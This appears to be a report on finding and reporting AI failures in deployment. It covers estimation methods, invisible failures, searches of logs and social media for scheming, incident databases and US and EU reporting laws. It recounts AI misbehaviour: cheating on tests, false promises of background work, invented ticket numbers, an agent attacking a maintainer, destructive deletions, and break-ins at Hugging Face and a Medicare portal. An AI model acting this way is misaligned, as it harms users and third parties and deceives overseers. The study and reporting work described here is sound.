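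In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. The company rejected methods that made the models less capable. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during its search, in Petri's simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Withholding these benchmarks was a useful precaution, because a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of Claude's work. Anthropic acknowledges that these tests are only proxies for behaviour in real use, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

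The final check comes after release. If the repair worked, reports of forgetfulness per million resumed conversations should fall to about the rate for other conversations. Kutasov and colleagues likewise end their procedure by monitoring for the expected improvement and for unexpected side effects.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

After repairing the faults in the reports, an administrator may want to know how many kinds of failure have yet to appear. The Good–Turing rule gives a simple estimate:

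chance that the next report is of a new type ≈ number of types reported exactly once ÷ total number of reports

If 12 of 200 reports are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next report will be of a new type is about 12/200, or 6%. A report picked at random from the 200 and treated as the last to arrive would be the first of its type only if none of the other 199 shared that type, which is true of 12 of the 200. The next report is in much the same position as that last one.

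The Good–Turing rule comes from wartime codebreaking. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The 2025 paper also cites a proof that the rule always does nearly as well as a method that has advance information about the true probabilities.

The time since the last discovery is a much worse guide, as *STADS* (2018) shows with an automatic search for faults in image-handling software. After 12 hours and 63.6 million test inputs, 447 of the paths taken through the program had come up only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had come up only once, and the estimated chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million. Yet the latest new path had been found 18 minutes before the first check and 31 seconds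 before the second, which wrongly suggested that discoveries were becoming more frequent.

The estimate depends on how the administrator defines a type. If the administrator splits "wrong dose" into a separate type for each medicine, the number of types reported once might rise from 12 to 40, and the estimate from 6% to 20%. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors into 14 types by the wearer's activity. When they also divided them by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, they had 78 types, and a larger share of use fell into types with few examples. Merging types lowers the estimated unseen share without making the system safer, so an administrator who wants to follow the estimate over time has to keep the definition fixed.

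The rule also assumes that reports are independent and that future reports will come from the same mix of users, uses and versions. A new feature can immediately produce new types of failure, even if the estimate was low the day before. If someone wrongly files a failure under a familiar type, that failure is left out of the count.

With only 200 reports, the 6% is a rough estimate. An administrator who keeps checking and stops at the first low figure will also tend to stop when the figure is low by chance. Li and colleagues developed an upper limit that stays valid however often someone checks it, using bets like those in the test on reports. They applied it to all kinds of coding session, whether or not anyone had complained. When they repeatedly drew sessions at random from a collection of about 5,000, they needed about 3,000 draws on average to establish with 95% confidence that the next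 session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new type of failure.

In that experiment, every session had a reliable label showing whether it contained a failure. When a less reliable automatic judge did most of the labelling, the method needed only about 900 reliable labels but had to examine about 8,900 sessions. The method can also correct for a difference between the mix of tasks in the test and the mix in real use, as long as the developer knows how they differ.

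A low estimate does not rule out severe failures. Li and colleagues point out that a failure too rare to appear in any sample could still do enormous damage. An estimate based on field reports also covers only the failures that people report. If nurses never notice a particular dosing error, it will not appear among the types reported once, however many reports the hospital collects.

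## Finding failures that users do not report

If a hospital receives no reports of wrong doses, its AI assistant's summaries may be accurate, or its staff may not be comparing them with the doctors' notes. The absence of reports is stronger evidence of accuracy when failures are more likely to be reported. Suppose one failure in 1,000 is reported. By the rule of three, there could have been up to about 3,000 failures without a single report. If nobody can notice a failure, it can happen any number of times without being reported.

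### Why people say nothing

People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they have trouble spotting a wrong one. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) describes a "confidence trap", in which the model states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it. The conversation looks like a success, and the user may seem satisfied.

Users may also not report a fault because they like it. The woman who quarrelled with her sister had no reason to complain about an assistant that took her side. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* lists overreliance, manipulation and inappropriate attachment to an AI system among the harms that develop through repeated use. Someone who has grown attached to an assistant is unlikely to report the attachment.

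Other users may blame a bad result on their own loosely worded request. It is hard to know how common this is, because people who think the mistake was theirs have no reason to tell anyone. Companies can encourage this self-blame, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it at first implied that Claude Code's users were largely responsible for the tool's decline.

Dissatisfied users can also leave without reporting the problem. Someone who closes the window after a useless answer may look the same in the developer's logs as someone who got what they needed.

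### Failures that leave no sign in the conversation

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how many failures users do not complain about. They call a failure invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of it, such as correcting the model or expressing annoyance.

The researchers took 196,704 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, after removing jailbreak attempts, explicit material and unclear requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each conversation with whichever of 28 signals applied, such as the model contradicting itself. The researchers then set aside 28,141 conversations that ended in an immediate refusal. The model failed to meet the user's goal in 29,640 of the remaining 168,563 conversations (about 18%). Of these failures, 23,058 (78%) were invisible.

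The two most common kinds of invisible failure were the confidence trap and "the drift", in which the model answers a different but related question. The third most common was a catch-all category for failures that no other signal explained.

The 78% figure is partly due to short conversations. In 63.5% of them, the user sent only one message and so had no later chance to object. When Potts and Sudhof counted only conversations with more than one user message, 54.7% of failures were invisible. This is a better estimate of how often people who keep talking to a model don't object to a failure. Even fewer failures would reach a reporting scheme, because most people who type "that's wrong" into a chat do not then fill in a form.

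All these figures depend on the labelling model. Potts and Sudhof adjusted its instructions using 60 conversations they had reviewed by hand, and each later checked 100 more. But they read those conversations alongside the model's analysis, which makes it easier to agree with the model. In a later version of the paper, with a new labelling method, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed in 41.7% of a sample of single exchanges. The share of failures that were invisible hardly changed, at 79%, so it seems to depend less on the method than the failure rate does.

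The share of failures that were visible also varied with the task. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can check an answer by running the code. In creative writing, the model often misunderstood the request without the user objecting. An administrator can therefore treat a lack of complaints from programmers as slightly stronger evidence that the model worked than a lack of complaints from people who want help with a story.

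### Whether newer models would fail in the same ways

Potts and Sudhof had a more capable model, Claude Opus, analyse 1,044 of the failed conversations to find out whether these failures were limited to old models. It judged that 91% of the failures involved the interaction, such as how the user expressed the request or how the model presented its answer, and not only a lack of capability. In the most common pattern, found in 79% of failures, the model answered fluently when it should have asked what the user meant.

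Opus also judged that 94% of the failures involving the interaction, or about 86% of all the failures, would persist with a more capable model. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are not ground truth. The distinction between interaction failures and capability failures is also blurred, because recognising an ambiguous request is itself a capability that developers can train models to improve.

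The later version of the paper includes a more direct test. The researchers gave 2,000 of the old requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. If 86% of the failures had persisted, the rate would have been about 36%.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Each test was a single exchange, so the newer models had little chance to drift off the subject or repeat themselves. Opus 4.6 was also grading itself and models of similar ability, and it may have missed mistakes that it would make too. But for the true rate to be 36%, it would have to have missed more than two failures for each one it found.

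Some kinds of failure persisted in Claude Sonnet 4.6. It answered without asking for a needed clarification in 21.7% of exchanges, compared with 39.5% for the old models, and gave people more than they had asked for in 27.9%, up from 17.2%. The researchers' argument therefore holds for the kinds of failure but not for how often they occur.

Most of the newer models' failures also counted as invisible, but this does not show how people react to newer models, because the researchers generated the answers themselves and no user saw them.

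### Looking for conversations in which the user's mood worsens

Even when users do not complain, their later messages may show that something went wrong. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI uses such messages to search past ChatGPT conversations for failures. The search covers only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models.

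An AI judge, which does not need a list of faults to expect, looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It considers whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change, quotes the evidence and scores the severity of the fault from 0 to 7. AI models then group similar diagnoses and summarise each group.

In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. It was unclear from the request whether the macro should clear cells in certain columns or remove entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed the rows, without asking first or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and replied, surprised and annoyed, that the macro had deleted all their data. A grader who saw only the code could easily have passed it, because only the user's reply revealed the mistake.

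In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and said when the task would be done, although it could not do this. The user waited for hours, asked it to hurry and grew more frustrated. ChatGPT then contradicted its earlier progress reports and said that it could not do the work. The judge inferred from these contradictions that the promises had been false.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The signal is useful but fairly weak. Suppose, as an invented example, that the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations there would be

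10,000 × 2% = 200 violations where the mood worsened

90,000 × 1% = 900 violations elsewhere

A developer who examined only the conversations in which the user's mood worsened would miss 900 of the 1,100 violations, or 82%. The judge may also be more likely to find fault with an answer when its input shows that the user was unhappy, which could account for some of the doubling.

Sheahan tested three models as judges against the labels of human experts. GPT-5 was better than the older o3 and o1 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and its severity scores were closer to the experts'. But the test contained a higher proportion of problem conversations than real use does, which makes a judge's alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. For example, a judge might detect 90% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of harmless conversations. About 95% of its alarms would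 be correct in a test where half the conversations contained violations, but only about 15% would be correct in real use if 1% of conversations did. The developer would therefore need people to check a sample from each group of diagnoses before acting on that group.

As a further check, the judges compared three ChatGPT models and found differences that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5 being less warm than GPT-4o. This shows that the judges can detect a widespread change in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that they can find a rare fault that nobody knows about.

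### Bad behaviour that pleases the user

Searching for conversations in which the user's mood worsens is a poor way to find flattery. Many people enjoyed talking to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so their mood would have stayed the same or improved. The mood of the woman in the family quarrel would not have worsened either. She may later regret losing touch with her sister, but by then she may be in a different conversation.

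The signal is also unreliable when the harm falls on someone other than the user. Sheahan describes a user who wanted to make a girl cry and got step-by-step advice from ChatGPT. The judge found the conversation because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. The search might have missed a more confident user who received the same advice. In another conversation, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found this conversation, in what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", because the pleading in the message looked like the user's own distress.

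A developer can partly fill this gap by having the judge also read randomly chosen conversations. With the invented rates above, 1,000 random conversations would contain about 11 violations, compared with 20 in 1,000 conversations with a worsening mood. But the random sample includes contented users and gives an estimate of the overall rate. To find a fault like the one in the family quarrel, the judge would have to read all of a person's conversations over several weeks, which intrudes much further on their privacy.

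OpenAI uses users' mood only to choose which conversations to examine, and does not train its models to improve it. Rewarding a model for keeping people cheerful could encourage flattery, as thumbs-up clicks probably did in GPT-4o.

### Searching posts that users have made public

Some people post a screenshot on social media instead of contacting the developer. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for such posts. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project.

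They define scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals, those that differ from what the developer or user intends. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. For example, an agent that openly ignores an instruction to stop would count.

The researchers collected posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 and filtered them in four steps:

| Step | Posts or incidents left |
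|---|---|
| Search for posts that mention AI, use words suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 posts |
| Have a cheap AI model discard posts that are clearly irrelevant, keeping doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
| Have Claude Opus 4.6 score the evidence from 0 to 9, and keep scores of 5 or more | 895 posts |
| Merge posts about the same event and remove experiments | 698 incidents |

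A score of 5 means the post contains clear evidence and scheming-related behaviour is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. On a test set of 52 posts, Opus agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other.

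The highest score went to an agent that had offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a volunteer who maintains the library rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him for "gatekeeping". In another case, xAI's chatbot Grok spent months inventing ticket numbers and review queues for a user's suggested edits to an online encyclopedia. This closely resembles ChatGPT's promises of background work, which OpenAI found by a different method.

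Some of the most damaging incidents may have been mistakes. For example, when a user told Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, it deleted everything on one of the user's drives, including years of photographs. The researchers acknowledge that misunderstood instructions could explain this as well as scheming could. It is therefore safer to treat the 698 incidents as documented misbehaviour than as scheming.

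### What the 4.9-fold rise could mean

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first AI filter rose 1.7-fold, and the number of posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. More discussion of AI therefore doesn't explain the whole rise in incidents.

Models may have become more prone to misbehave, or people may simply have been using agents much more. Several new agents and coding models came out during those five months, including the popular open-source agent OpenClaw. If people ran five times as many agents and each was as likely to misbehave as before, incidents would also rise about fivefold. More capable agents can also do more damage when they go wrong, which gives people more reason to post about it. People may also have become better at documenting what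 they saw, so that more posts reached a score of 5. The researchers mention all these possibilities but cannot choose between them, because they don't know how much people were using agents overall.

Later counts have been uneven. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the project, now called the Loss of Control Observatory, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. June's count was therefore only about half that of the last month in the study. These swings within a few months suggest that the count depends on other factors besides the models' tendency to misbehave, such as which products are popular and what people feel like posting about.

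Software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. Nurses, patients and people chatting about their families are less likely to post transcripts, and many employees are not allowed to. The search can find failures that users did not report to the model's developer, but it misses any that nobody noticed.

### Monitoring compared with volunteered reports

| Method | Coverage | Main bias | Privacy cost | Who can run it |
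|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels on a broad sample of conversations | Failures that show in the text, even if nobody objected | Repeats the labelling model's mistakes | High for private conversations, lower if users agreed to publish them | Developers; outsiders with public conversations |
| AI judges on conversations with a worsening mood | Failures that upset the user, including unfamiliar ones | Misses failures that users enjoy or do not notice | High, because software reads private conversations | Developers; businesses that keep their own logs |
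| Search of public posts | Many companies' products, but only what people notice and post | Favours dramatic failures and software developers | Lower, though posts may include other people's details | Anyone with access to the posts |
| Field reports | Whatever people notice, including effects outside the conversation | Favours people who know about the form and take the time | Low if people choose what to share | Developers, customer organisations or outside bodies |

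Field reports can contain information that isn't in any transcript. The sister in the family quarrel knows which accusations are false and what the advice did to the family, but an AI judge has only the other woman's account. Similarly, a judge that reads the hospital's summaries can't detect a wrong dose unless it also has the original notes.

Using public posts still raises some privacy problems. Shaffer Shane and colleagues stripped out usernames before reviewing the posts and used only AI models that do not retain inputs for training. But their paper links to the posts it describes, so readers can see who wrote them. A developer that searches private conversations has to be more careful. For instance, it can show staff only summaries of each group of failures until they need a particular transcript.

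Developers can see far more than outsiders. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. The Loss of Control Observatory had recorded just over 1,600 incidents in 2026 by its July count. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them suggests how much activity never reaches a public post.

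Outsiders can sometimes find misbehaviour without help from users or developers, by looking for traces that agents leave on the internet. The research organisation Transluce publishes such cases in *Incident Investigations*. In October 2026 it described agents that had tried to get past websites' checks for automated visitors while working on benchmark tasks, though it had not established that any of them succeeded. In another case, it found what looked like an agent searching historical newspapers but could not identify the model or who was running it, so there was no known developer to send a report to.

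## Reporting failures to public databases and regulators

A developer can fix a fault without telling anyone outside the company. If the supplier of the hospital's software quietly corrects the misread decimal comma, companies that make similar software will not know to test for it. Regulators cannot see whether several products share the fault, and outsiders cannot check the supplier's account of it.

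A single disclosure can help other developers find similar failures. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that once this was known, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

### What public databases collect

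Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to publish. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database covers cases in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. A public leaderboard encourages people to submit more cases.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which finds cases in reputable news media. It counts only cases where harm has happened, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or damage to property. If an AI model recommended a wrong dose and a nurse caught it in time, the case could go into the AI Incident Database but would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

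The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. This 55% rise does not show that AI systems failed at a higher rate, because the database does not measure how much they were used. The count also depends on what journalists cover and how much time contributors have.

What counts as one incident is unclear. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes to many people. For example, GPT-4o's flattery could be counted as one incident or as millions.

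Databases are more useful for finding examples than for measuring trends, but even the examples often lack technical detail. Wei and Heim (2026) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, whereas a US database of dam failures draws on records from federal programmes and dam engineers. AI developers hold the equivalent records but rarely contribute them.

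### Testing filters on documented failures

Researchers can still use public cases to test safeguards. For *RealHarm* (2025), researchers at the AI testing company Giskard collected problematic chatbot conversations from publicly reported incidents. They then tested whether existing moderation filters and guardrails, which check messages and block harmful ones, would have prevented the incidents. They found a significant gap in protection.

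The most common hazard in the collection was misinformation, which is hard for such filters to catch. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, the answer contains no abusive or violent language to detect, and a filter would need the shop's real policy to recognise the mistake.

The collection cannot be used to estimate how often filters fail in ordinary use, because conversations that a filter blocks rarely become news. Most publicly reported incidents therefore come from systems whose safeguards had failed or did not exist.

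### The case for adverse event reporting

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had not tested for safety. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring drug companies to provide evidence that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 it also required them to report adverse reactions to drugs already on sale, because tests before sale can miss rare harms.

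*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes adverse event reporting for AI. Developers and users would report specified harms and near misses to a government body or its partner, which would look for patterns and pass on warnings.

Gailmard and colleagues argue that regulators currently know far less than developers about how AI systems fail. They find that listed companies, which have to tell investors about important risks, tend to discuss AI in general terms and without technical detail. Researchers who looked for 307 known AI incidents at 21 listed companies could identify only seven in the companies' securities filings. The companies did not necessarily break any rule by leaving out the rest, because they have to disclose what would matter to an investor, and a failure that seriously harms one person may not affect a large company's finances.

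Another argument for a reporting system is that it costs less to start than licensing or audits, which require many experts from the beginning. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year. A reporting system can begin with a few kinds of event and use agencies that already collect reports. For example, failures of AI in medical devices could go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

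Reports could also help settle arguments about regulation by showing which harms are real and which are less common than people feared. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a short version of the proposal for policymakers, compares AI with social media. Social media companies did not have to monitor or report harms systematically, so policymakers learned about many problems only after they became crises.

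Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring reports only for a narrow set of severe events, and mainly from developers. Reporting would be voluntary for everyone else and for less severe harms. The public would have access to anonymised data. In medicine, an academic project called RADAR used independent investigations to find some serious drug reactions faster than the FDA did alone.

The researchers had no established reporting system for general-purpose AI to study, so their evidence comes from 21 studies of US reporting systems in other industries. They acknowledge that their proposed system would also face the denominator problem and miss failures that nobody recognises. AI also changes faster than most medicines, so a developer may have replaced a model by the time a regulator has enough reports to see a pattern.

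### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identify seven choices that the designers of a reporting system have to make:

| Choice | Main options | Experience elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from failures, or holding companies responsible | Few systems do both, because fear of penalties discourages reports |
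| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims or others; a regulator or a body that cannot punish | Pesticide reports involve farm workers, doctors and poison control centres, among others |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most safety systems do not accept reports about rights |
| Stage of the problem | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm |
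| Obligation | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory reporting mostly covers severe harm |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Anonymity helps individuals who fear retaliation; companies usually have to identify themselves |
| Follow-up | Sharing, publication, audits or penalties | 22 US agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicates |

Compulsory reporting produces information that companies might not volunteer. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. Compulsory reporting may also change behaviour. In another study they cite, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average after US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general.

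The wording of a reporting duty affects which failures companies report. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the attacker had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had a 13.1% fall in complaints about data breaches.

Voluntary reporting can work well too, but it depends on trust. The US aviation scheme run by NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the rail regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

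Wei and Heim suspect AI may turn out more like rail. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of the aviation regulator's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. AI failures also occur in many different industries, so a single scheme would have to deal with hospitals, banks and schools as well as developers.

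### Legal reporting duties in December 2026

California and the European Union require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models |
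| What they must report | A "critical safety incident" | The same | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after establishing it or having good reason to believe it occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline in the code |
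| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

California's *SB 53* sets deadlines for developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (the statute is available on Counsel Stack, a legal website). The public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review developers' reports. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will mostly depend on an anonymised annual summary, due to start in 2027.

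New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" results in harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
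- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few specified ways of contributing to such harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. In New York, large developers that fail to report an incident will face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

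The EU's definition is broader. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers any incident that leads directly or indirectly to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The duty to report has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

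Companies can meet the duty by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), though they may choose another way. Those that sign the safety part of the code agree to send a first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

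The time limit runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving the incident. It does not have to report near misses separately, but it should mention any that seem connected with a serious incident.

Separate EU rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the requirements for these systems. The EU has delayed the main high-risk rules, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for systems in the law's list of sensitive uses.

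### The breach of Hugging Face

In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Kara, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

This is unsurprising, because a break-in that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage meets none of the definition's first three conditions. It could meet the fourth only if the model had also deceived its own developer in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe. New York's shorter deadline would make no difference to a similar breach in 2027, because the definition is the same.

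OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The EU's code explicitly counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone is hurt. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. The investigations that followed the breach were voluntary, and their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

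### Subtle failures below the thresholds

If a company can break into another's systems without having to report it in California, most subtle failures will not reach the reporting threshold either. For example, a patient's death caused by the hospital's assistant changing 2.5 mg to 25 mg would probably not be a critical safety incident, because it involves no stolen weights, loss of control or deception, and one death is far below the limit for a catastrophe.

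A company that follows the EU code would have to report the death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. But it might never learn this. The hospital could attribute the death to the patient's illness, and even if staff found the wrong dose, they might contact the company that sold the software rather than the one that developed the model.

GPT-4o's flattery would be a difficult case under the code, which requires a report when there is a reasonable suspicion that a model contributed to serious harm to someone's mental health. A developer that knew a user had a mental health crisis during long conversations with its model might therefore have to report it. The developer would not have to report that the model had begun to flatter almost everyone, although that information would be more useful to other developers. The estrangement of the two sisters would not qualify as an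 incident under any of these reporting systems.

Field reports could help a developer meet its legal duties. Under the code, companies should look for serious incidents in social media posts, police reports and research papers, and tell users how to report them. A death after a dosing error may look like a nurse's isolated mistake, but ten earlier reports of misplaced decimal commas would suggest that the model was involved. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission wants companies to record relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because it is easily lost or overwritten.

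### What companies disclose voluntarily

Developers can publish failures that the law does not require them to report. Fortune reported that, as of October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Other developers can learn from these cases, but there are few of them compared with the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly examining in September.

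A voluntary disclosure can also come late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but according to Information Age, the Australian government did not hear about it until September. California's 15-day deadline would have applied only if the breach had met the state's definition of a reportable incident.

Employees may know about failures that their company has not published. OpenAI said in 2024 that its staff could raise concerns through an anonymous hotline. Managers can ignore internal reports, so employees also need a safe way to contact the authorities. The EU code's examples of good practice include reminding staff every year of the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. California allows its attorney general to pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal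 government, and exempts the reports from public records requests.

Developers also share some information with each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how the companies use the agreement in practice. It covers only national security and public safety, so a discovery that thumbs-up clicks had made a model more sycophantic would probably fall outside it. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the agreement, also focuses on large-scale risks such as biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control in its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

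The US federal government has mostly encouraged this kind of sharing. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a centre for sharing information about AI security threats and told agencies to improve their ability to respond to incidents. Gailmard and colleagues consider this a useful start but also want reports of critical events to be compulsory. Congress had not passed a general law requiring such reports by early December 2026.

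### Arguments over wider duties

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would cover events like the Hugging Face breach and the cybersecurity exercises in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems. GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and checks that developers make the fixes they promise.

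Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, object to basing the reporting duty on the amount of computing used in training, because as models become more efficient, a smaller one can do the same damage. They would instead consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. They also want the duty to extend to companies that supply and use AI products, because a model's developer cannot see what goes wrong when a business runs an openly available model on its own computers.

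This second proposal would help more with subtle failures. The hospital and its software supplier are more likely than the model's developer to find a dosing error, but California's law requires reports only from developers of frontier models.

The main practical objection is the number of reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, an office that received 100 reports of harm a year would receive another 30,000 reports if reporting near misses became compulsory. Gailmard and colleagues warn that too many minor reports can hide the serious ones, so they would start with a narrow reporting duty. Vague rules also make evasion easier. US carmakers used unclear reporting requirements to deny that defects were related to safety, in one case before recalling cars for the same defects.

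For subtle failures, regulators could reduce much of the burden by asking for summaries of recurring faults instead of a report on every bad answer. The EU code already lets companies combine similar serious incidents in one report. A quarterly summary could describe each fault, the number of people who reported it, the amount of use and what the developer did about it. The amount of use would give regulators the denominator for a failure rate, which public databases lack. A dangerous fault would still need its own report, because a quarterly summary would be too slow.

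Companies also worry that a report could be used against them in court. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. Fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to keep fewer records. Reporting deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident similarly give it a reason not to investigate too closely.

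GovAI therefore suggests trying "safe harbour" rules, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. This protection could make it harder for victims to hold a company responsible. Gailmard and colleagues would withhold it for wilful negligence or misconduct. Another option, used in aviation, is to send reports meant for learning to a body with no power to punish and leave penalties to a separate regulator.

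A regulator may need to withhold a report because it describes an unrepaired security flaw that attackers could use, or because it includes a transcript containing a patient's medical history. But the regulator can often describe a subtle failure without revealing anything sensitive. For example, a warning that an assistant misreads decimal commas in Portuguese notes would help other hospitals check their software and would be little use to attackers.
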